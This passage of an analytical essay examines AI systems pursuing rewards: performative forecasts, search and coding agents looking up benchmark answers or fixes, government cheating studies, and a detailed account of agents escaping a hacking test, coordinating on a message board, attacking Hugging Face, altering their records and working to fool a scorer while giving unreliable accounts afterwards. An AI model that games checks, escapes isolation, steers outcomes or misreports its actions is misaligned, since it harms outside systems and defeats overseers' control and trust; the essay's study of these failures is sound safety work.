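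Training on events that haven't happened yet solves the problem. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models up to 500 questions each evening, collected the outcomes the next evening and updated the models. Over eight days, accuracy and Brier scores generally improved. About 36% of the questions had no available outcome in time, so the work on them was wasted.

Live training also leaves a day between the forecast and the score. During that day, the effects of what the model did can still change its reward, so the end of the episode no longer limits the horizon as it does in mathematics. Han and colleagues' models could only search the web, and their forecasts were stored until the outcomes were known. Some questions would be safe even if the forecasts were published, since no forecast will change the highest temperature in Dallas. But another of their example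 questions is which words Google will say on its next earnings call, and Google's executives could read a published forecast before they speak.

### When the forecast changes the event

People have more reason to act on AI forecasts now that the best ones are about as good as experts'. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, cites a July finding of probable parity on another benchmark.

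Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans. Wilson's figures support "equal" better than "beat", and professionals still took the four highest individual places. These standings also don't measure what reinforcement learning on forecasts adds. Mantic's system had already beaten most professionals in a tournament in the autumn of 2025 without that training.

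A forecast that changes the probability of what it forecasts is a performative prediction. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and nervous readers withdraw their money. The probability of a run becomes

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Only one forecast is still accurate after people have read it, namely 0.5, because f(0.5) = 0.5. Putting f(p) in place of q in the earlier formula gives an average loss of

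(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Forecast error term | Unpredictability term | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.2100 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.2100 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

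The only accurate forecast gets the worst score. A forecast of 0 or 1 is slightly wrong, but announcing it makes the event so much more predictable that the loss falls to 0.1. The two extremes score equally well, although one makes a bank run nine times as likely as the other. This is a pure case of the influence condition, since it requires neither tools nor a flaw in the checker.

Training on resolved questions doesn't create this incentive. The bank had already failed or survived before the model wrote anything, so f is constant and the honest forecast scores best. The erased rounds of a counterfactual oracle work the same way. In proving that their reward favours honest forecasts, Ye and colleagues explicitly assume that the outcome doesn't depend on the model's forecasting policy.

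Live training on published forecasts does create the incentive. If the developer publishes one forecast per question and reinforces whichever forecasts score best, training pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1, in line with the last column of the table. GRPO could weaken this effect, because all the attempts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose seven attempts give a forecast of 0.5, one gives 1, and the newspaper prints their average, 0.5625. The probability of a run is then 0.55. The forecast of 1 has an average loss of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the others, so training discourages the extreme forecast.

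A model might still steer outcomes even if training never gave it an incentive to. One model might report what it believes, while another picks whichever forecast it expects to score best. The two models look identical in training, like the two possible goals in CoinRun, and would differ only once people read their forecasts.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this among several ways a model could come to make such forecasts. Another is selection outside training, for instance through economic competition. If customers keep buying from whichever service has the best published record, the market favours forecasts that make themselves come true, even if no developer trained for them.

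### Scoring forecasts that people will read

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a class of rules that avoids this for yes-or-no questions. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examined the problem more generally, assuming that the forecaster knows how its forecasts affect events and the person asking doesn't. For every strictly proper rule, they found cases in which the only accurate forecast isn't the one that scores best. Under fairly mild assumptions, the two are almost never the same. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

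Their own example of a bank run uses a more complicated curve, on which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate. Announcing that a run is certain gets the best Brier score, an average loss of 0.054, even though the announcement makes a run only 94.6% likely.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to an accurate one, provided that the forecaster's influence is limited. The rule has to make errors expensive compared with what the forecaster gains by moving the event. An exponential rule shows how this can work. A forecast of p earns

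e^(kp) × (1 + k(1 − p)) if the event happens, and e^(kp) × (1 − kp) if it doesn't.

With f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the best forecast under this rule is 0.5 + 4/k. If k is 40, the best forecast is 0.6, which makes the event's probability 0.58, so the forecast is nearly accurate. But the possible rewards range from about −9 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁷, which would be very hard to train on. For questions with more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to accurate.

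Another option is to change how the forecaster learns. If it repeatedly fits its forecast to the latest results and ignores its own effect on them, it settles at or near an accurate forecast. In the simple example, a forecast of 90% produces runs 82% of the time, a forecast of 82% produces them 75.6% of the time, and so on down to 50%. An accurate forecast can still do harm, because with the more complicated curve the forecaster could settle at 90% when 10% would have been just as accurate and much better for the bank.

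Hudson asks the forecaster what would happen under each action that people might take in response to the forecast. Since the forecast affects the world through that response, a forecast for a given action no longer changes its own outcome. But the forecaster can still influence which action people choose. In Hudson's example, a user wants a project to succeed and has two plans, with a 50% and a 25% chance of success. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it reports both chances honestly, the user picks the first plan and the forecaster averages −0.69. If it falsely reports a 20% chance for the first plan, the user picks the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the forecaster's average score rises to −0.56.

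The remedy is to have two forecasters compete, each receiving its own score minus the other's. For each plan, the user relies on the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one forecaster honestly gives the first plan a 50% chance and the other says 20%, the user still picks that plan, and the dishonest forecaster's score averages −0.92, compared with −0.69 for the honest one. When both know the odds, neither gains by steering the user to a more predictable plan, because that would raise both scores equally. Hudson proves that if each forecaster responds optimally to the other, the user chooses the best plan and gets accurate forecasts for it.

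This proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than its rival about the second plan, it could gain by steering the user toward that plan. The user also has to stick to the decision rule when the forecasts conflict, which may mean ignoring the more pessimistic one. And the scheme needs good conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists first among the things AI forecasters may not yet do well.

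In Hudson's toy environment, models learned to manipulate the user's choice, and training them to compete could remove this behavior. Neither Han and colleagues nor the teams that trained language models on resolved questions report a model steering a real event. Their experiments were unlikely to reveal steering, because the events were either already over or took place while the forecasts were in storage. A direct test would use questions whose outcomes readers can affect, randomly publish some forecasts and hide the others, and check whether the model gives more extreme probabilities when it expects people to read them.

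## 2025 to 2026: models with search tools that look up the answer

Models that search for news before making a forecast can come across a page that reports the outcome. They can also look up the answers to settled questions, which may be online before training starts.

### Learning to search from the final score

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended R1-Zero's kind of training to questions that call for outside facts. The model reasons in writing and, when it lacks a fact, can send a search query and read the passages that come back. It can keep reasoning and searching until it gives an answer or reaches a step limit. It is rewarded only for matching the stored answer, not for writing good queries or using reliable sources.

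This was enough to teach the model to search. Across seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored on average 41% higher than it did with standard ways of supplying search results. *ReSearch* (2025), published the same month, also trained its models without worked examples of reasoning with a search engine. A month later, *DeepResearcher* (2025) moved the training onto the live web. In 2026, Ye and colleagues trained a forecasting model in much the same way, using its Brier score to teach it what to look up.

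Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved passages when they adjust the network, since the model didn't write them. This keeps training from teaching the model to recite web pages, but training still makes the queries that preceded a right answer more likely. A query that happens to find the test question with its answer printed underneath gets as much credit as one that finds useful evidence.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard question. In four it researches the question properly, and one of those four gets the right answer. In the other four it finds a page with the answer and copies it. GRPO gives each of the five right answers an advantage of +0.77, whether researched or copied, and each of the three wrong ones −1.29. The copying attempts therefore average +0.77 and the research attempts −0.77. Training will shift the model towards copying, although the formula doesn't compare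 the two methods.

When a model copies a correct answer, the checker is right to accept it. The search tool gives the model access to information on other people's computers, not influence over the checker. That information arrives within the episode, and using it usually doesn't reduce the model's reward. A model that can run programs can reach even more, and the US standards agency NIST notes that running code opens up "many new opportunities to find unintended ways to solve evaluation tasks".

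*DeepResearcher* screens out questions that the model can already answer from memory, because the model could earn reward on them without searching. Removing questions whose answers are on the web is much harder, since the model is supposed to use the web.

### Research, answer lookup and forbidden sources

Suppose a medical exam question asks which drug suits a patient. The model might read about the drugs in a reference work, which is the research its developers want. It might find the same question and its answer on an exam-preparation site, which is answer lookup. Or it might use a site that its instructions exclude. Answer lookup doesn't necessarily break a rule, and an excluded site may contain only ordinary facts. Someone has to see what the model read to establish that it looked up the answer, and must also know its instructions to establish that it broke them.

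In software, it is especially hard to distinguish legitimate research from looking up the answer. Programmers routinely read a project's version history, a record of its past versions with a note on each change, to find out where a bug came from. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, counts this as ordinary debugging even if the old code resembles the solution. It counts material as a leak only if it dates from after the task's starting point, concerns the same problem and influenced what the agent submitted. A program that runs tests on the finished code can't check any of these conditions.

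Researchers also disagree about fixes that a model remembers from its training text. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, treats them as honest work, while Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, count writing them out as a shortcut. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) avoids such judgements by banning web access and the usual commands for reading the history. It accepts that some agents will then miss information that the task description links to.

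### Test answers on the web

Copies of popular tests are easy to find online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) used the title term for cases where a search during a test brings up material derived from that test. They examined three search agents from the company Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the test with its answers for 80 to 86 questions, or about 3.4%. The copies were on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. In one case, an agent discarded the answer it had calculated and used the one it had found.

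When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the score on the whole exam by at most about half a point. The counts don't show that the agents were looking for the test, since an ordinary query can bring up a copy of the question. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's data previews.

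Answers to older tests leak more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied six medical tests in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). The questions on these tests often circulate on exam-preparation sites and forums. On one test, an agent could find leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, and when it found one, it was right more than 95% of the time. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another test.

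Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but this assumes that the questions with and without leaks were equally hard. On one test, the agent answered 88.0% of questions correctly when its search results included sites that host test material, and 92.8% when they didn't. Harder questions may have led to longer searches, which turned up more of these sites.

Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately searched for the protected answers to BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* summarises Anthropic's account from March 2026. In two tasks the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. It confirmed one by an ordinary search and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach in 16 more tasks and failed. In four cases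 it switched entirely from searching for the answer to searching for the test, and never gave a usable answer.

In one of these tasks, the model searched in twelve languages and processed about 30 million tokens before it looked for another route. The doubt condition would predict this, since hundreds of honest searches had already failed. The behaviour is equally consistent with a model trying to get a high score and one just trying to find the answer. Anthropic did not consider it a safety failure, because nobody had restricted the search.

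The leaked answers had very little effect on the model's score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists 11 unintended solutions in a version of the test where a lead agent directs several sub-agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right. Anthropic also found 11 unintended solutions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a related model, but that model got only five of the questions right in the rerun.

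Opus 4.6 reached unintended solutions on 0.87% of questions with sub-agents and 0.24% with a single agent. More agents run more searches, so the higher rate may not reflect a greater tendency to look for the test.

### Coding agents that find the fix

Lookup matters much more in programming tests of the SWE-bench family, which use real bugs that somebody has since fixed. In many of them, the agent's copy of the project still contained later changes, including the fix. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removed these changes from 300 tasks and retested eight models. None scored higher than before, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell the most, by 8.0 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites a similar comparison in which 186 of one model's passes became failures after the leaks were closed, while 15 failures became passes.

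Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the coding-software company Cursor had an AI model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. Opus found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the version history in 9%. Of its successful solutions, 63% were retrieved fixes. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted the web, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

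These figures suggest that Opus often looked up fixes it could have worked out. Of every 100 tasks, it passed 87, about 55 of them (63%) with a retrieved fix, but it passed only 14 fewer when it couldn't look fixes up. So it could probably have solved around three quarters of those 55 by itself. Looking up a fix takes so little effort that a small doubt about working one out would be enough to justify it, even for a model that compared the two options.

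All of these are tests, but the same thing happens in training. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents for many kinds of task, reports that models earned reward by taking fixes from the version history and by copying a finished implementation left in another folder. The developers then removed the leaked material.

Gui argues that such environments teach models a habit of looking for the answer, which persists when there is nothing to find. He gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, with three runs each. The models had no network access, and he had removed all later changes from the projects' history. Nearly every model still looked for the fix. The models typically began with honest work and searched the history when they got stuck, and some went on to search the rest of the disk. More models tended to look for the fix on harder tasks.

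One would expect a habit to persist without reward. But Gui did not have the models' training records, and a model trying to find a leak would also have to search before it could rule one out.

Ludwig and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, changed the instructions as well as the network access. Their ordinary instructions neither allowed nor prohibited looking for an existing solution. The alternative told the agent to work only from the supplied project and not to use later changes, outside sources or remembered solutions. Three AI judges read every run. The results for one of the three models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on 300 tasks were:

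| Instructions and network access | Runs with a shortcut attempt | Runs passed with a shortcut's help | All runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, network on | 90.1% | 72.1% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary, network off | 91.0% | 26.3% | 76.9% |
| Clear rule, network on | 13.8% | 5.7% | 76.9% |
| Clear rule, network off | 13.2% | 6.6% | 79.0% |

Switching off the network made shortcuts less successful, but agents tried them no less often. A clear rule against shortcuts prevented most attempts, which suggests that many of them were innocent. A programmer who found that somebody had already fixed a bug would normally use the fix, and without the rule, nobody had told these agents to do otherwise.

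On a separate set of original tasks, the three models attempted shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs under the ordinary instructions, but no model passed more than 7.7% of its runs that way. Because the shortcuts seldom succeeded, the attempts look more like Gui's habit than a calculation of what would work.

Gui found almost none of this in Claude Opus 4.8. The model's only flagged command was a reasonable step in fixing a build, and he concluded that recent Claude models had overcome the problem. Jain's audit of the same model contradicts that conclusion, but the set-ups were very different, since Gui's agents could only read files and had no web access. Jain also notes that the model made more attempts when told to keep working without stopping. The rate of lookup therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

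### The American and British reviews

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old test records for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where the agent finds information that gives away the solution, from grader gaming, where it exploits the scoring program. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded by using answers or walkthroughs from the web. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% succeeded by using newer versions of the code. Grader gaming reached 4.8% on a third test, where agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

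The counts behind these percentages are very small. CAISI found three successful lookups by GPT-5 and one by o3 on Cybench, and two by o3 on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4 read some later changes in the version history, but never the official fix for its own task. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret answer to at least one hacking puzzle, and none succeeded. These models were from 2025 or earlier, so the low rates may not hold for later models.

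In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five newer models on hacking tasks with stated rules. It counted any action that the rules prohibited or that fell outside the task's scope, whether or not it worked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

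| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, so it has a margin of error of about three points either way. The order of the three OpenAI models may therefore be due to chance. All the rates are lower bounds, because the AI monitor that read the runs may have missed some attempts.

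Only some of these attempts involved looking up the answer. The models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the testing software for the answer. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and attributes the differences largely to how each developer trains its models. Jain, by contrast, found that blocking access to the fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point and the newer Opus 4.8's by as many as 14, though he saw no such increase among OpenAI's models. His findings are compatible with AISI's explanation, because looking up fixes can become more common in one developer's new models without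 doing so in a competitor's.

Asking the models afterwards what they had done was not reliable. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI accepts that they may have misunderstood the rules. The rules for a hacking test can be confusing, since the model has to break into one system and leave neighbouring ones alone. But misunderstanding doesn't explain every case, because in some runs the model considered in its chain of thought whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead.

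### Fresh questions, transcript review and blocked sites

New or private questions keep answers out of a model's training text, but *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that the model can still obtain an answer during the test. For example, if a private question is drawn from a bug with a public fix, the model can look up the fix. Shortcuts had low success on Ludwig and colleagues' original tasks, which suggests that new questions protect a test better if nobody has published a solution. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) similarly changes public tests in some tasks so that the agent has never seen the expected results.

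Angulo and colleagues also argue that someone has to review the record of each run, because the same model can look up an answer in one run and not in the next. CAISI gave three AI reviewers a list of known kinds of cheating, and people confirmed the successful cases. AISI found the chain of thought a poor guide to cheating, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. Records of searches and commands are better evidence, but reviewers miss cases there too. On one medical test, Wang and colleagues' detector caught 83.3% of the leaked answers that people had identified.

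A reviewer of that quality could help in training if the developer gave no reward for lookups the reviewer caught. Copying would then be rewarded about 17% of the time, assuming the copied answers are always right. In the earlier example honest research was rewarded 25% of the time, so training would favour research. On a question where research succeeds only one time in ten, copying would still be rewarded more often. The model might also learn which kinds of lookup the reviewer misses.

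Blocking sites leaves fewer answers for a model to find, but it is hard to block every site that has them. Han and colleagues found that most of the benefit of searching remained after they blocked Hugging Face, so other sites may also have held leaked answers. The AI company Poolside considered blocking the code-sharing site GitHub and found this "trickier in practice". *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found, using forecasting questions, that filters meant to show only pages from before a certain date also leak. It recommends a frozen copy of the web.

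Cutting off the network altogether works better, but it prevents the model from learning to do online research, which the developer may want it to learn. The isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

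## July 2026: agents that took access and computing power to pass a test

Before July 2026, developers had described models taking resources beyond their task, but the best-known cases support the oracle argument less than they seem to.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced Sakana AI's system for running experiments and writing research papers with language models, at about $15 a paper. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, reports that the system edited code to extend its time limit from two hours to four, and that one of its runs called itself. The extra time was useful and available. But the system dates from August 2024, before o1, and a programmer whose experiment kept timing out might well raise the limit too, without seeing it as taking anything.

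*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. ROME's training is closer to the kind the oracle argument is about, because software tests for each task provided the feedback. During training, a ROME agent diverted processors from their assigned work. This supports the argument only if the agent did so to improve its score, which the diversion alone doesn't establish.

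### What the test rewarded

ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to extract a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI's scoring program checked only whether the flag was right. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave this test to two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size that it had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

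Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access, though it could install software packages from an internal server. The agents closely resembled the classical oracle in that the test rewarded a single string that a program could check, but their abilities were completely different because they could run any command on their own machines. Since this was a test, the score didn't change the models, so any pursuit of a high score had to come from habits or aims they already had.

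OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board on the package server, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents exploited flaws in several organisations' systems, and some altered parts of their own records. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

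Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, those on the board made up 6% of them. Most of the agents never took part.

### Hard tasks and long runs

If doubt about the answer drives the search for resources, agents with unsolvable tasks should search hardest, and they did. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

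Many of the 198 probably had no intended solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, or 269 to 359 tasks, which is well over 198. Either the estimate is too high, or models had found some correct flags by another route, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted them.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident found that agents were also more likely to join the board if they had more tokens to reason with, and some had far more than any OpenAI product allows. An agent that runs for longer has more time to come across the board, so this doesn't necessarily mean that longer reasoning made agents more willing to break rules.

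Either way, a longer run relaxes the horizon condition. About 65 hours passed between the start of the main board and the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server, so an agent with a two-hour budget could not have used anything found there, but one that ran for several days could. The board extended the horizon further because notes stayed on it after the agents that wrote them had stopped running. The agent that started the board later passed its findings to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget.

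### What the agents sought and what they gained

The agents looked for internet access, login credentials, private files and one another's help. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had used substantial computing power to find a way to the open internet. These agents mostly used computation to get access, whereas the AI in Bostrom's scenario gathers hardware so that it can calculate more.

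The agents did gain computing power in one important way, by pooling it. The board let them combine the work and computing of runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, so a limit on each agent's budget no longer limited the total that went into a problem. The agents also ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and on a machine that another organisation had rented, but mainly to reach the internet and collect credentials and data rather than for heavy calculation.

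None of this raised their scores. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title as the full report, that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any task. It gave them the right flag, which OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents tried for days to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

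The agents had the right answer but kept working because they doubted that it would be accepted. This is uncomfortably close to Bostrom's example of an AI that makes the million paperclips it was asked for and then keeps counting them.

The natural reply to the factory example was that even a small downside should make an agent stop checking, and at least one agent did reason that way. METR quotes it weighing up an experiment on the scoring program. The agent put the possible benefit at under 5% and the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20%, so it dropped the idea. Like Omohundro's robot, it considered only the risk to its own task and gave no weight to anyone else's losses.

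### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to the spring. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package server and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed for its task, and other agents soon began to find such notes and write their own.

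Agents sometimes earned rewards by going out of bounds. One had to publish a post showing a particular "updated" time, on a page with no way to set the time. It gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. Another had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it. Both earned the reward because the checker tested only the result, which was correct.

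OpenAI then reviewed the chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the internal model. Out-of-bounds probing became more common as the run went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at roughly the same rate, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

The rise in probing is unsurprising, because training reinforces tricks most strongly on impossible tasks, where every honest attempt fails. But OpenAI reported trends from only one run, with no comparison run in which such tricks earned no reward. It says the rewards may have contributed to what happened in July, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

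The notes are harder to explain by reward alone, because training like R1-Zero's does not reward an attempt for helping later ones. OpenAI believes the habit spread from training with an official teamwork tool, where helping other agents earns reward. Many of the notes also seem to have begun as memory aids for the agents that wrote them.

### Looking for solutions or studying the scorer

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and in August it described attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked.

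METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI model read their reasoning and labelled their motives, with as many labels per agent as applied:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
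| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, labelled the agents' motives. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%. This split is uncertain because METR didn't have time to check the labels closely, and because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer behaved.

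The two motives correspond to different warnings about oracles. An agent that looks for a solution seeks information to help it answer, as Yudkowsky expected, while one that studies the scorer in order to fool it is trying to influence its judge. The agents could already produce the right flag by the time of the attack, so a search for the answer can't explain most of what followed. OpenAI accepts this about the later stage, and says agents kept working on Hugging Face days after finding the flag because of their reasoning about the scoring code. The search for solutions seems to explain how the trouble started, and the imagined second check explains why it lasted so long.

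The agents' behavior is some evidence that they aimed at the reward. They had been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail, so an agent that cared about the instructions would have had to stop once it found the task impossible. Many agents instead worked on making it look as if they had used the flaw, which an agent that cared about passing had a reason to do. This is better evidence for the goal condition than R1-Zero's mathematics scores, but it comes from reading what models wrote in a single chaotic episode. Controlled tests of reward-seeking can separate the explanations more cleanly.

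### Access for the group

According to OpenAI, some of these agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that the group might find useful, whereas the classical oracle gathers resources to improve its own answer. This behavior is the closest in the episode to Omohundro's drives, because the agents collected access before they had a specific use for it.

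Some agents gave up their own chances. Some experiments on the scoring program required an agent to end its run, so coordinators on the board recruited volunteers. One recruit had a very large budget left but believed its record already disqualified it. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," and agreed to go ahead.

The second sentence doesn't follow for a system that cares only about its own reward. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and it could try an experiment that would end its own run but has a 10% chance of finding a trick that lets 300 other agents pass. The agent would lose 0.02 of expected reward, and the others would gain 30 expected passes. A system that maximises its own reward will refuse. If its chance of passing falls to zero, it becomes indifferent and still has no reason to volunteer.

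So the sacrifices are more consistent with a model that has learned to be a good teammate than with a reward-maximising oracle. They are also consistent with a model that follows any plausible instruction. METR sampled 30 agents and traced the assignments of 9 of them, directly or through other agents, to a single coordinating agent. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

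### How unusual the conditions were

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, and in several ways it was. The test asked the models to hack, so breaking into a computer was close to the assigned work. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full abilities, and it wasn't monitoring the chains of thought in these runs. A large part of the test was probably impossible, and the main model's training had made it unusually reluctant to give up.

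After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions customers get, instead of the minimal instructions researchers use. NVIDIA's study of coding agents had found a similar but smaller effect from a clear rule against shortcuts. But the ExploitGym agents already had a clear rule about which flaw to use, and those on the board spent days looking for ways around it.

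A 100-fold reduction is also less reassuring when there are many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would break into outside systems, that is 1,000 agents, and cutting the rate 100-fold still leaves 10. A single agent started the main board, and more than 50 others were posting on it within a few hours.

Some agents refused to take part. One read posts on the board about the attack, called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. METR found that such objections rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One of them wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human,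 and none that tried.

All this makes the episode a poor guide to how often an ordinary assistant would behave this way. It matters less when the episode is used to test the oracle argument, which was always about what happens when all the conditions hold together. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis probably didn't meet them all. But the ExploitGym agents had tasks they couldn't finish, days to work on them, a way out of their isolation and no penalty they knew of for using it, and many of those that found the way out used it.

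### Paying a model to stop

Among other planned changes, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders will reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Credit for stopping, like partial credit for admitting failure, may not be enough by itself if exploits work often, but it can be enough if graders catch some of the exploits. Suppose success earns 1, a safe stop earns 0.4 and an exploit works 60% of the time. If the graders catch half of the successful exploits and give them nothing, an exploit's average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and stopping becomes the better choice. Exploits will work more often for a more capable model, or for a group that shares its discoveries, so the graders will have to catch a larger share of them or give more credit for stopping.

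To reward a model for stopping on broken tasks, a developer also has to know which tasks are broken. It can break some on purpose and reward stopping on those. Deciding when to reward stopping is much harder with tasks like ExploitGym's 198, where nobody could be sure which were impossible and which were just very hard. Too much reward for stopping would teach a model to give up on the hard ones, which OpenAI also doesn't want because it considers persistence crucial for complex problems.

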